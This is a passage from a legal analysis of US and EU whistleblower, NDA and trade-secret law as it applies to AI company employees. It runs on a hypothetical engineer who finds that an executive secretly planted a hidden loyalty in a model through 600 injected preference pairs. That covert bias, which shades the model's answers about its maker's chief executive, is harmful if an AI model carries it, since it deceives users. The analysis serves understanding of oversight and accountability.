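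The rule probably influences employers more through lawyers' advice than through its penalties. Arnold & Porter tells employers to write into their agreements that employees may report to government agencies and take part in official proceedings. The engineer should check her own agreement for such a clause. If the agreement permits her report, she doesn't have to persuade a judge to weigh one public interest against another.

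But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would help her only if the company had also misled investors about the model. The rule also doesn't mention taking documents, and a company would argue that an employee who may not copy files can still contact the SEC.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to sign an agreement with broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to LawAI, the agreement would have barred anyone who signed it from criticising the company for life, even if they used only public information.

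A non-disparagement term can bar people from criticising a company even when they reveal no secrets. Suppose a former employee carefully questions a public model about rival chief executives and finds that it favours the head of the company that made it. She has used nothing confidential, and any journalist could publish the same results, but if she had signed an agreement like OpenAI's, she would breach it by publishing them.

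*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign. Threatening someone's equity can be more effective than threatening to sue, because a company that sues has to convince a judge before it gets any money, whereas one that withholds equity leaves the employee to sue. The sums are also large. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median annual pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity.

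OpenAI apologised soon after the news broke and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and think the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. LawAI notes that the law that had allowed OpenAI to use the agreements did not change. Another company could still have written similar terms, subject to the SEC's rule and any court ruling on them.

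In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements were too broad to let them raise concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's agreements broke securities laws and regulations, including the rule that NDAs must exempt reports to the agency.

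The open letter was fairly moderate about trade secrets. It asked companies to let employees raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators, independent experts and the public, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. It also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories thus treated trade secrets as a narrower category than confidential information, a distinction most NDAs do not make.

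That distinction would help the engineer with some of her evidence. She could describe the bias in public, and perhaps quote the executive's order, without revealing how the company trains its models. Publishing the 600 preference pairs would be harder to reconcile with the letter, because they reveal the technique as well as the wrongdoing. The letter was also only a request, which companies could decline without breaking the law.

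### California's limits on NDAs

An older restriction, in California Labor Code § 1102.5(a), applies to employers of every kind. An employer may not make, adopt or enforce a rule, regulation or policy that prevents employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to the government or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. The subdivision doesn't mention contracts, but a company that enforces an NDA as a workplace policy would have trouble relying on that omission.

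Subdivision (g) considerably limits this protection by excluding from Section 1102.5 policies that implement the confidentiality of trade secret information and employers' actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. An AI company can plausibly call most of its technical files trade secrets. On a broad reading of the exclusion, the engineer could safely report that an executive ordered a bias, but the company could fire her for handing over the preference pairs that prove it.

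Federal law, in § 1833(b), lets the engineer give trade secrets to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation, so she can argue that such a report does not breach the secrets' confidentiality. The company would reply that § 1833(b) only removes liability, and that firing her isn't the same as holding her liable. Both readings fit the wording, but the engineer's makes more sense of the two statutes together, since it would be odd for one law to allow a confidential report and another to let the company fire her for making it.

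SB 53, signed in September 2025, added § 1107.1, which does mention contracts. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the only publicly known ones were xAI and OpenAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The section protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says it is unclear how many employees that includes, and the engineer might not qualify because her job is to train models.

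In FindLaw's text of the section, subdivision (a) bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing information about a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Subdivision (b) bars the developer from entering into a contract that prevents the employee from making a disclosure "protected under Section 1102.5".

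The difference in wording between (a) and (b) may decide whether the engineer can use trade secrets as evidence. Subdivision (b) covers reports of any violation of law, but it depends on § 1102.5, and the company can argue that the older section's exclusion of trade secrets also applies. Subdivision (b) also lacks the word "enforce", so a company could argue that it doesn't affect an NDA signed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Subdivision (a) contains no exclusion for trade secrets, and it covers the enforcement of old contracts.

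Subdivision (a) covers far fewer subjects. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes control. A bias towards a chief executive falls far short of that. The engineer might do better with the transparency rules, which require the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If her company's framework promised a review of all post-training data and the executive's pairs had been added without one, she could report that breach.

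Neither subdivision lists the employee's own lawyer as a recipient, although the DTSA immunity does. A court would probably protect confidential legal advice on public-policy grounds, but the ban on contracts doesn't expressly cover it.

### Does a ban on preventing disclosure protect copying?

Section 1107.1 concerns contracts that prevent an employee from "disclosing" information, and neither it nor § 1102.5 mentions copying. But one can reasonably argue that a ban on copying can prevent disclosure in practice. If the contract forbids an employee to keep any evidence, she can make only unsupported accusations, and an official may do little with those.

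The company has a simpler argument based on the text. The engineer can disclose what she knows by describing it, and she can tell the attorney general which files to demand. A company also has security reasons, unrelated to whistleblowers, for forbidding private copies. LawAI notes that SB 53 treats the unauthorised removal of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A judge is unlikely to read the same Act as allowing an employee to take a checkpoint home.

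The engineer has a much stronger argument for keeping a one-page message, because keeping it poses little danger to anyone and may be the only way to show who gave the order. If the company punished her for keeping it, a judge could find that the company was really punishing her for the report. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company would still win if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A policy against private copies that it had enforced against other people would be good evidence of that.

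The remedies may also be too small to change how a company drafts its contracts. LawAI puts the state's fine for breaking the whistleblower rules at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A large developer probably has more reason to worry about lawsuits under § 1107.1, in which an employee can recover legal fees and ask for a temporary order while the case continues.

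### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals would restrict NDAs at AI companies. The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed amending that bill to ban agreements that impede reporting. The third is section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which is still a draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

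The table compares these texts with the California statutes.

| Text | Status | Effect on contracts | Trade secrets | Copying files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code § 1102.5 | In force | Bars rules and policies that prevent reports of violations | Subdivision (g) excludes them | No mention |
| Labor Code § 1107.1 | In force since January 2026 | Bars contracts that prevent listed reports | No mention, but (b) depends on § 1102.5 | No mention |
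| S.1792 | Referred to a Senate committee in May 2025 | Makes waivers of its rights unenforceable | No mention | No mention |
| Ban on impeding agreements | Proposed amendment to S.1792 | Would bar terms that appear to restrict reports | No mention | No mention |
| Section 113 | Discussion draft | Makes waivers of its rights unenforceable | No mention | No mention |

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons gave S.1792 a second chance by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Obernolte and Trahan have turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced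 in House*. They introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. Senate bill would protect employees and contractors from retaliation for "any lawful act" in providing information to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor. Employers have argued that the word "lawful" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act excludes copying documents from protection. Congress could settle the question in AI cases by adding a sentence on whether copying is protected. If it passes the bill as written, judges will probably have to decide whether the protection covers copying preference data, the same dispute that arose over the expense records in Vannoy's files.

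Under the bill, no contract can waive or alter "the rights and remedies provided for in this section". Gitau and colleagues conclude that an employer could not enforce an NDA against someone who makes a protected disclosure. That reading is plausible, but the clause doesn't mention NDAs, and the main right in the section is protection from discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment". If the company sued an employee, the employee would have to show that the lawsuit was discrimination of that kind. Adding a sentence that makes NDAs unenforceable against protected disclosures would remove the doubt.

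S.1792 would also protect some reports that the DTSA immunity does not, because the immunity covers only suspected violations of law. The bill would protect reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee gave an agency a confidential file showing a danger that no statute addresses, the bill would forbid the company to fire her for it, but she could not use the immunity if the company sued her over the trade secrets in the file.

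Rights that an employee can't waive are most useful to someone who knows about them and is willing to risk a dispute, but a larger group stays silent because the contract appears to forbid speaking. To address this, Gitau and colleagues drafted a clause, modelled on the SEC's rule, that would bar any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected activity. An AI company could then break the law simply by keeping a vague NDA in its hiring papers.

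This seems the most useful of the proposed changes for the engineer, who has told nobody yet and has only her contract to go by. But it would not settle whether she may copy anything, because the bill would still protect only lawful acts in providing information. It would also need a means of enforcement. The bill's complaint procedure covers only retaliation, and an employee who stays silent because of her contract has usually suffered none.

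Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft uses the same words about lawful acts and waivers, but its main definition covers only violations of federal law. It also protects any lawful disclosure under two paragraphs of the statute for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. A court would have to decide how rules for civil servants apply to an engineer at a private company. Section 113 omits trade secrets, which is more striking because the draft deals with them in detail elsewhere. Developers would have to show independent auditors unredacted records, and could impose confidentiality requirements only if they tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The draft has no such rule for an employee who found the same records.

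The draft could also weaken California's protections. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not general laws. Section 1102.5 would remain enforceable because it applies to every employer. A frontier developer could challenge § 1107.1 as a law aimed at AI companies, and the state could answer that a rule about employment contracts doesn't regulate model development. If the draft blocked SB 53's transparency rules, an employee would have no violation of them to report.

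Both federal approaches treat the theft of AI models as a danger in itself. S.1792 protects people who report security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology. Unlike SB 53, the House draft counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident even if no harm results. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps that definition. If the engineer walked out with the two-terabyte checkpoint, the company could describe her act as a critical safety incident.

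### The companies' case for narrow exceptions

AI companies have a serious reason to resist broad exceptions to their NDAs. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and research secrets by hiring one employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research that their rivals could soon use. LawAI also warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

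None of the laws and bills described here protects an employee who gives a secret to her next employer, so the argument about poaching has much less force against them than against a law that protects disclosure to anyone. A rival gains nothing when the engineer hands preference pairs to a state attorney general, if the office keeps them confidential. LawAI suggests that a designated government channel with experience handling sensitive AI information could reduce the remaining risk, especially if the law protected no other channel.

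Companies have a better case on copying, because an employee who keeps files "for a future report" and then joins a competitor looks the same from outside as one who took them for the competitor. A legislature could protect whistleblowers who copy files and still meet much of this concern by requiring them to deliver the copy promptly to a lawyer or an agency and keep nothing themselves. None of the bills contains such a rule, so honest whistleblowers would lack clear permission to copy files, and companies would not know which copies they could still treat as theft.

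The conflict is sharpest over disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels had failed, or if the employee reasonably believed that using them would be futile, that it would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence, or that there was an imminent and serious danger. They acknowledge that this would be new in the United States, although EU law already protects some public disclosures. Under such a rule, the engineer might be able to publish the executive's order after a regulator had ignored it. But if she published the preference pairs, every competitor could read them, and a court could not make them secret again.

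## What EU law protects: acquiring as well as disclosing

If the engineer worked in Paris or Dublin, two EU directives would apply to the copy on her private drive as well as to any disclosure. The DTSA immunity mentions only disclosure, so American lawyers still argue about the copying that comes first. In the EU, Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for people who acquire, use or disclose a secret to reveal wrongdoing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, gives broader protection to people who report certain breaches of EU law, and removes most liability for acquiring what they report. Prosecutors can still sometimes charge a person for taking files, as they did with two employees of an accounting firm in Luxembourg.

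A directive requires each member state to pass laws that achieve a given result. The engineer would therefore rely on the French or Irish law implementing the directive, and the details vary from country to country. The Whistleblower Directive sets only minimum standards, so a government may give whistleblowers more protection.

### The exception in trade secret law

Under Article 5(b), a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and did so to protect the general public interest. The engineer would probably lose without this exception, because Article 4(2)(a) makes unauthorised copying of files unlawful and the company has not allowed her to copy anything. The exception means she can admit the copying and still win. An American defendant has to argue that the copying was not misappropriation, or that the immunity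 extends to it, as Michael Pircio did in Ohio.

"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" must cover some lawful conduct, because the words would add nothing if they covered only illegal acts. This helps an employee who can't name a statute that a hidden loyalty violates, whereas the American immunity requires a suspected violation of law. But the Trade Secrets Directive doesn't define either word, so a company could argue that every developer decides how its model talks about people, and that a flattering tone is a product decision. The employee's best reply is that the company hid the decision from its users.

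She would also have to show why she acted. The American immunity covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a violation. Article 5(b) doesn't contain that word, but a public-interest purpose may be harder to prove, because a judge can check who received a file but can only infer why somebody took it. For a claim about copying, the court would presumably look at her purpose when she made the copy. An employee who saves files as leverage in a pay dispute and reports them a year later has a weak case.

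Article 5(b) has no list of permitted recipients, so it could protect a disclosure to a newspaper, which § 1833(b) never does. Article 5(a) adds a separate exception for exercising freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media. Joshua Callington, whose defence failed in Illinois because he had gone to *The New York Times*, could have raised these exceptions in Europe, though judges there would still have looked at how much he took. Under Recital 21, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, courts should consider the value of the secret and the seriousness and impact of the defendant's conduct.

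Recital 20, which explains the exception, doesn't quite match the article. Under the article, the exception depends on what the person was trying to do. The recital covers cases where disclosure "serves the public interest" and "directly relevant" wrongdoing "is revealed", which suggests that the wrongdoing must be real and that the secret must bear on it. If the engineer's 600 preference pairs turn out to be an honest attempt to correct a model that had been unfair to the chief executive, she acted to reveal misconduct that didn't exist. The recital allows a court to excuse a defendant who had "every reason to believe in good faith" that her conduct qualified. That standard is demanding, and an American who only suspects a violation and tells an official may be better protected if she turns out to be wrong.

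Employers and their critics disagreed about the exception before it became law. In February 2016 the German business associations BDI and BDA objected in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the protection for informants was too strong, since companies couldn't act against either the acquisition or the disclosure of a secret. In May, IP-Watch's *EU Council Green Lights Trade Secrets Directive* (2016) reported that the text had cleared the European Parliament despite concerns that its protection for whistleblowers was weak. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, replied that people acting in good faith would have adequate protection, and that national authorities would decide whether a disclosure had been necessary to denounce wrongdoing. This reply gives the critics some support, because Article 5(b) doesn't mention necessity, and a judge who added that requirement could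 make the exception much narrower than the employers feared.

The exception blocks only the civil remedies that the Trade Secrets Directive provides, such as damages and injunctions. It doesn't prevent a dismissal or a prosecution. Under Recital 39, the directive does not affect contract law, so the company could still try to sue over the engineer's NDA. The American immunity covers less conduct, but it removes criminal as well as civil liability under trade secret law. Governments may give trade secret owners stronger rights than the directive requires, but under Article 1 they must keep the exceptions in Article 5.

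### What the Whistleblower Directive requires

Article 6 of the Whistleblower Directive protects a person only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach within the directive's scope, and reports it by a permitted route. It sets no condition about motive, so a grudge or the hope of a promotion should not matter. The protection extends to contractors, job applicants and former employees, and to colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish in her place.

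The scope is narrower than "misconduct" and covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and personal data. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, so a company that exploits a gap in the wording of a consumer law may still commit one. Reasonable suspicions of a breach also count, as do attempts to conceal one. If the engineer's company had advertised its model as impartial, her report would most naturally fall under consumer protection. If it had promised nothing, she would have more trouble finding a rule it had breached, or would have to hope that her country had extended protection to other subjects, as Article 2(2) allows.

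Under Article 21(3), reporting persons incur no liability for acquiring or accessing the information they report, provided that the acquisition or access "did not constitute a self-standing criminal offence". Recital 92 explains that an employee with lawful access to a document may reveal its contents, copy it or remove it from the premises, even in breach of a contract that makes it the company's property. No American statute discussed so far addresses copying so directly.

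The recital goes further than most American judges would. It extends the immunity to people who open a colleague's emails, or open files they don't normally use at work, as long as this raises only civil, administrative or employment law issues. National criminal law still governs crimes such as hacking and trespassing. The man in *Brown Jordan v. Carmicle*, who lost his job after opening colleagues' accounts with a universal password, might have fared better in an EU country, unless its hacking law covered what he did, in which case he could have been prosecuted.

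The immunity for copying is limited to "the information which is reported or publicly disclosed". If the engineer copied all two million training examples and reported only the 600 pairs, Article 21(3) would not excuse her for copying the other 1,999,400. As worded, the immunity also requires a report, so it would not cover her if the company found the copy on her drive the day before she planned to file. A judge might well protect her anyway, given the purpose of the directive, but the engineer would be wise to leave as little time as possible between copying and reporting.

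### The "necessary" condition

Article 21(2) removes liability "of any kind" for a report if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary for revealing a breach. This resembles the standard of reasonable necessity that Mary Cafasso failed to meet in the Ninth Circuit. The European test is a little more lenient because it depends on what the person reasonably believed at the time, even if she was wrong. According to recital 91, the protection does not cover "superfluous information" revealed without such grounds. An employee who sends a regulator an entire folder because she has no time to sort it could lose protection for the irrelevant part but keep it for the rest.

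Article 21(7) applies the same condition to lawsuits, expressly including those over the disclosure of trade secrets. If the company sues a whistleblower, she can rely on her report to seek dismissal. Recital 97 adds that the company should have to prove that she does not meet the directive's conditions. In the United States the burden falls on the defendant, which is why Timothy Loftus could not get Unum's claim dismissed at the start. A recital guides the interpretation of a directive but creates no duty by itself, so a national law that left the burden on the employee could be challenged but would not be obviously invalid.

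In a dispute over a dismissal, Article 21(5) also presumes retaliation once an employee shows that she reported a breach and suffered harm at work. The employer must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the dismissal. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the employee would have to prove the link between her report and the harm.

Article 24 prevents any agreement or employment policy from waiving or limiting these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. An NDA therefore can't forbid a protected report in the EU, and the engineer would not need a judge to weigh one public policy against another. She would still need to meet the directive's conditions. Someone who publishes a general complaint about her former employer has not reported a breach, so Article 24 does not protect her from a non-disparagement clause.

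### Where a whistleblower may report

The Whistleblower Directive allows a person to report inside the company, to a public authority, or in some cases to the public. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel and normally give feedback within three months. Article 10 lets a whistleblower skip that channel and go directly to the authority, which matters if the executive who ordered the bias also supervises the people who run the channel. The authority must respond within three months, or six in justified cases, and must not use or disclose any trade secrets in the report beyond what proper follow-up requires.

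Article 15 protects public disclosure in three situations:

- She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may conceal or destroy evidence.

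A company can quietly retrain a model, so the engineer could argue that the last situation applies to her. That argument is weaker if she already has copies of the executive's messages that she can give the authority, because the company can then no longer destroy the only record of the order. Waiting for the authority also doesn't guarantee that she may publish later, because under recital 79 a decision that a breach is clearly minor and needs no further action can be appropriate follow-up.

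These routes don't include her own lawyer, although § 1833(b) expressly names attorneys. Article 20 requires member states to provide access to independent advice, and national rules on lawyers' confidentiality would normally protect a consultation. But a consultation is not a "report" under Article 5. If the company sued over files she showed her lawyer before reporting anything, she would probably have to rely on Article 5(d) of the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects acts done for a legitimate interest that the law recognises. The Whistleblower Directive also leaves national rules on legal privilege untouched, so messages that the executive copied to the company's lawyers remain risky to hand over.

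### How the two directives fit together

Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive treats any acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if EU or national law allows it. Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, a qualifying report containing trade secrets counts as allowed. A whistleblower who satisfies that directive has therefore disclosed the secret lawfully and does not need the exception in Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive. Under Recital 98, the two directives are complementary, and the Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions remain available for disclosures outside the Whistleblower Directive's scope.

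| | US immunity, § 1833(b) | Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5(b) | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered, unless it is a separate crime |
| What the person reveals | A suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | A breach of EU law in a listed area |
| State of mind | Solely to report or investigate | To protect the general public interest | Reasonable belief that the report is true and necessary |
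| Recipients | Officials and lawyers | No list | The company, authorities, sometimes the public |
| Claims it blocks | Civil and criminal claims under trade secret law | Civil trade secret claims | Liability of almost every kind, and retaliation |

How far EU law protects the engineer depends on whether the secret bias breaks an EU rule. If the company has told consumers that its model treats all executives alike, the bias probably breaches consumer law, and the company may neither sue her nor fire her for reporting it to the authority. If the company has promised nothing and no EU rule forbids what it did, she can still invoke Article 5(b) against a trade secret claim, because a hidden bias is arguably misconduct. But neither directive protects her from dismissal, and the company can try a contract claim. LawAI criticised California's law for leaving the same gap.

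### When these rules reach AI companies

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes an official statement that the protection against retaliation covers such reports only from 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive for people working on AI gives the same date. An employee who reported earlier could still qualify for protection if the reported conduct also breached a law in one of the areas the directive lists, such as data protection.

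The EU amended the Act shortly before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation delays the rules on high-risk AI systems, which include systems that companies use in sensitive areas such as hiring. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company does not infringe a duty that does not yet apply. The directive covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur, but an employee would find it hard to persuade an authority to act on one more than a year ahead.

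Even now, a hidden loyalty may not infringe the AI Act. Article 5 bans deceptive techniques only if they distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A model that plays down a data leak to protect its maker's chief executive would rarely meet that test, though one that steered voters or investors for a hidden beneficiary might. The bans that the Digital Omnibus added concern sexual images of children and of people who did not consent, so they don't cover hidden loyalties. The engineer might do better to report a breach of consumer law, with the AI Act as a second ground.

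The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people professionally connected to the provider of such a model can report in any EU language, stay anonymous and attach supporting documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask questions without learning the reporter's identity. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Reports to EU bodies count as external reports under Article 6(4) of the directive. A person who reports anonymously keeps her protection if the company later identifies her.

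Because the office accepts documents, it can examine a preference pair or a message for itself. That makes the channel more useful for reporting a hidden loyalty than one that takes only a written description. But a document isn't lawful to copy just because the office accepts it.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also covers companies outside Europe that offer general-purpose models there, although it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore have something to report to the AI Office, but European law would do little to protect her at home. If her employer sued in California, the court would most likely apply American law, and § 1833(b) covers disclosures only to American officials. She would be safer giving the files to an American authority and sending the AI Office a description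 that contains no trade secrets.

### National criminal law and the LuxLeaks prosecutions

The protection Article 21(3) gives depends on what each country treats as a crime. Copying that an American court might treat as a breach of company policy can be a crime under Luxembourg's criminal code. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) describes how prosecutors used the code against two employees of the accounting firm PwC. Both had given a journalist documents about the tax arrangements of multinational companies, in the affair known as LuxLeaks.

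The code punishes theft with one month to five years in prison, with a minimum of three months if the thief is an employee. It separately punishes fraudulent access to a computer system and breach of professional secrecy, and a person who keeps stolen material can also be guilty of laundering. The Luxembourg courts applied the theft offence to digital files. One of the two men, Raphaël Halet, had attached documents to draft emails in an account whose password he shared with the journalist. The appeal court held that he removed the data when he attached them, because they then left PwC's control. By contrast, the theft charge against Ivonne Saavedra in New Jersey was based on missing original documents.

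The exclusion in Article 21(3) for a "self-standing criminal offence" probably doesn't cover every unauthorised copy, even if copying a file is theft. A company could argue that it does, which would leave a whistleblower in Luxembourg with almost no protection under Article 21(3). But Recital 92 gives hacking and physical trespass as its examples of such crimes, and it expressly protects people who copy documents they can lawfully open. That protection would be meaningless if every unauthorised copy were a separate crime. The recital also preserves Article 21(7) for people who committed a crime to get their information, so a hacker who reports a breach might defeat a trade secret claim over the report and still go to prison for the hacking.

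The other man was Antoine Deltour, an auditor. On 13 October 2010, the day before he left PwC, he copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents. About 20,000 of them concerned tax, including 538 folders of advance agreements with the Luxembourg authorities. In the summer of 2011 he gave the tax documents to the journalist, who had asked for them. In 2016 a court gave him a twelve-month suspended sentence and a €1,500 fine.

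Luxembourg had two whistleblower provisions, but neither applied. The appeal court therefore turned to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In March 2017 it acquitted Deltour of breaching professional secrecy by giving the documents to the journalist. It upheld his conviction for taking them in October 2010, because he did not yet intend to make them public. It gave him a six-month suspended sentence and kept the fine.

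Luxembourg's highest court overturned that judgment in January 2018. It held that whistleblower status must in principle cover every offence the state prosecutes over the disclosure, because the protection would otherwise be ineffective. Judge Calabrese later reasoned similarly in Pircio's case. In May 2018 the appeal court acquitted Deltour of all offences concerning the documents he had given the journalist, including taking them.

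He had also copied PwC's internal training documents but had not passed them on, and the acquittal did not cover these. The appeal court considered that its earlier judgment on them had become final, and it suspended the pronouncement of a sentence. The outcome is a weak precedent because the court did not reconsider whether the defence could cover documents that a whistleblower takes but never uses. But it fits the wording the EU chose a year later, which protects the acquisition of what a person reports and leaves the rest to national law.

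### Halet and the weight of the theft

Halet gave the journalist only 16 documents (14 tax returns and two covering letters) between October and December 2012, months after a television programme had used Deltour's material. The Luxembourg appeal court accepted that he had acted in good faith, but found that the documents added nothing essential to the debate and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. It fined him €1,000, whereas Deltour, who had taken 45,000 pages, was almost completely acquitted in Luxembourg.

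Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but enforces the Convention in all the EU's member states and several other countries. On 14 February 2023 its Grand Chamber ruled for him by twelve votes to five. It used six criteria from its 2008 judgment in *Guja v. Moldova*:

- **Other channels.** The tax arrangements were legal and were PwC's normal business, so complaining to a manager would have been pointless. Halet could go straight to the media.
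- **Authenticity.** Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine.
- **Good faith.** He had not acted for profit or to harm his employer.
- **Public interest.** The tax returns helped ordinary people understand how well-known companies reduced their taxes.
- **Harm.** PwC's reputation suffered, as did its clients' interests, although the firm's turnover grew after one difficult year.
- **Severity of the penalty.** The fine was small, but a criminal conviction on top of a dismissal could deter other whistleblowers.

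The European Court of Human Rights disagreed with the Luxembourg judges mainly about the public interest. It held that a debate already under way can still benefit from new documents, and that someone may have to raise the alarm several times before the authorities respond. This would help the engineer if a newspaper had already reported that her company's model seemed biased, because her documents would still have value.

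Against disclosure, the court also weighed harms that the Luxembourg judges had left out, including harm to the public interest in preventing and punishing theft. It said it could not overlook that the disclosure involved "the theft of data". It still found that the public interest in the documents outweighed all the harms combined. Under the Convention, then, the way a person obtained the files counts against her but does not settle the case, even if taking them was a crime. In Saavedra's case, the New Jersey Supreme Court kept criminal law separate from the rules on retaliation.

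Under the judgment, the public interest in a disclosure depends on what it reveals. It is strongest for unlawful acts, weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weakest for matters that merely cause public controversy. A hidden loyalty that deceives customers in breach of consumer law would belong in the first group. One that breaks no law would probably belong in the second, and the engineer would then have to show more benefit to the public for the same harm. She might also have to explain why she did not complain internally, because a secret order from one executive is hardly the company's normal business and the board might not know about it.

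Four of the dissenting judges objected that the third group was so vague that almost anything could fall into it, even the health of a political leader. They also feared for professional secrecy, the legal duty that binds doctors, lawyers and auditors. The first objection is strong because a person deciding whether to copy a file can't know how judges will weigh six criteria years later. The second matters less for AI companies, whose engineers usually owe a contractual duty of confidentiality rather than a statutory one.

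Halet won more than ten years after he handed over the documents. The European Court of Human Rights awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards legal costs that he put at €77,309. The judgment was against Luxembourg, not PwC, which had dismissed him in December 2014. In a settlement that month, the firm limited its claim against him to a symbolic one euro, but it had also obtained permission to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets.

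## What disputes at AI companies reveal about sharing and taking files

Halet and Deltour worked for an accounting firm, and most of the Americans whose cases shaped the rules on copying worked for insurers, banks and manufacturers. AI companies have had their own disputes over confidential information, but no employee in the public ones took files to prove that a model had a hidden loyalty. OpenAI has fired at least five researchers it accused of leaking or mishandling information. Prosecutors and companies have also brought trade secret cases against people who allegedly took AI files for a competing business, and the engineer's employer would use the same law against her.

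### Leopold Aschenbrenner's safety document

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Riley recalls in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026). On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he lost his job after sharing a brainstorming paper on the safety and security measures that more capable AI would need. He said he had checked it for anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comments, and that colleagues often shared papers this way. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

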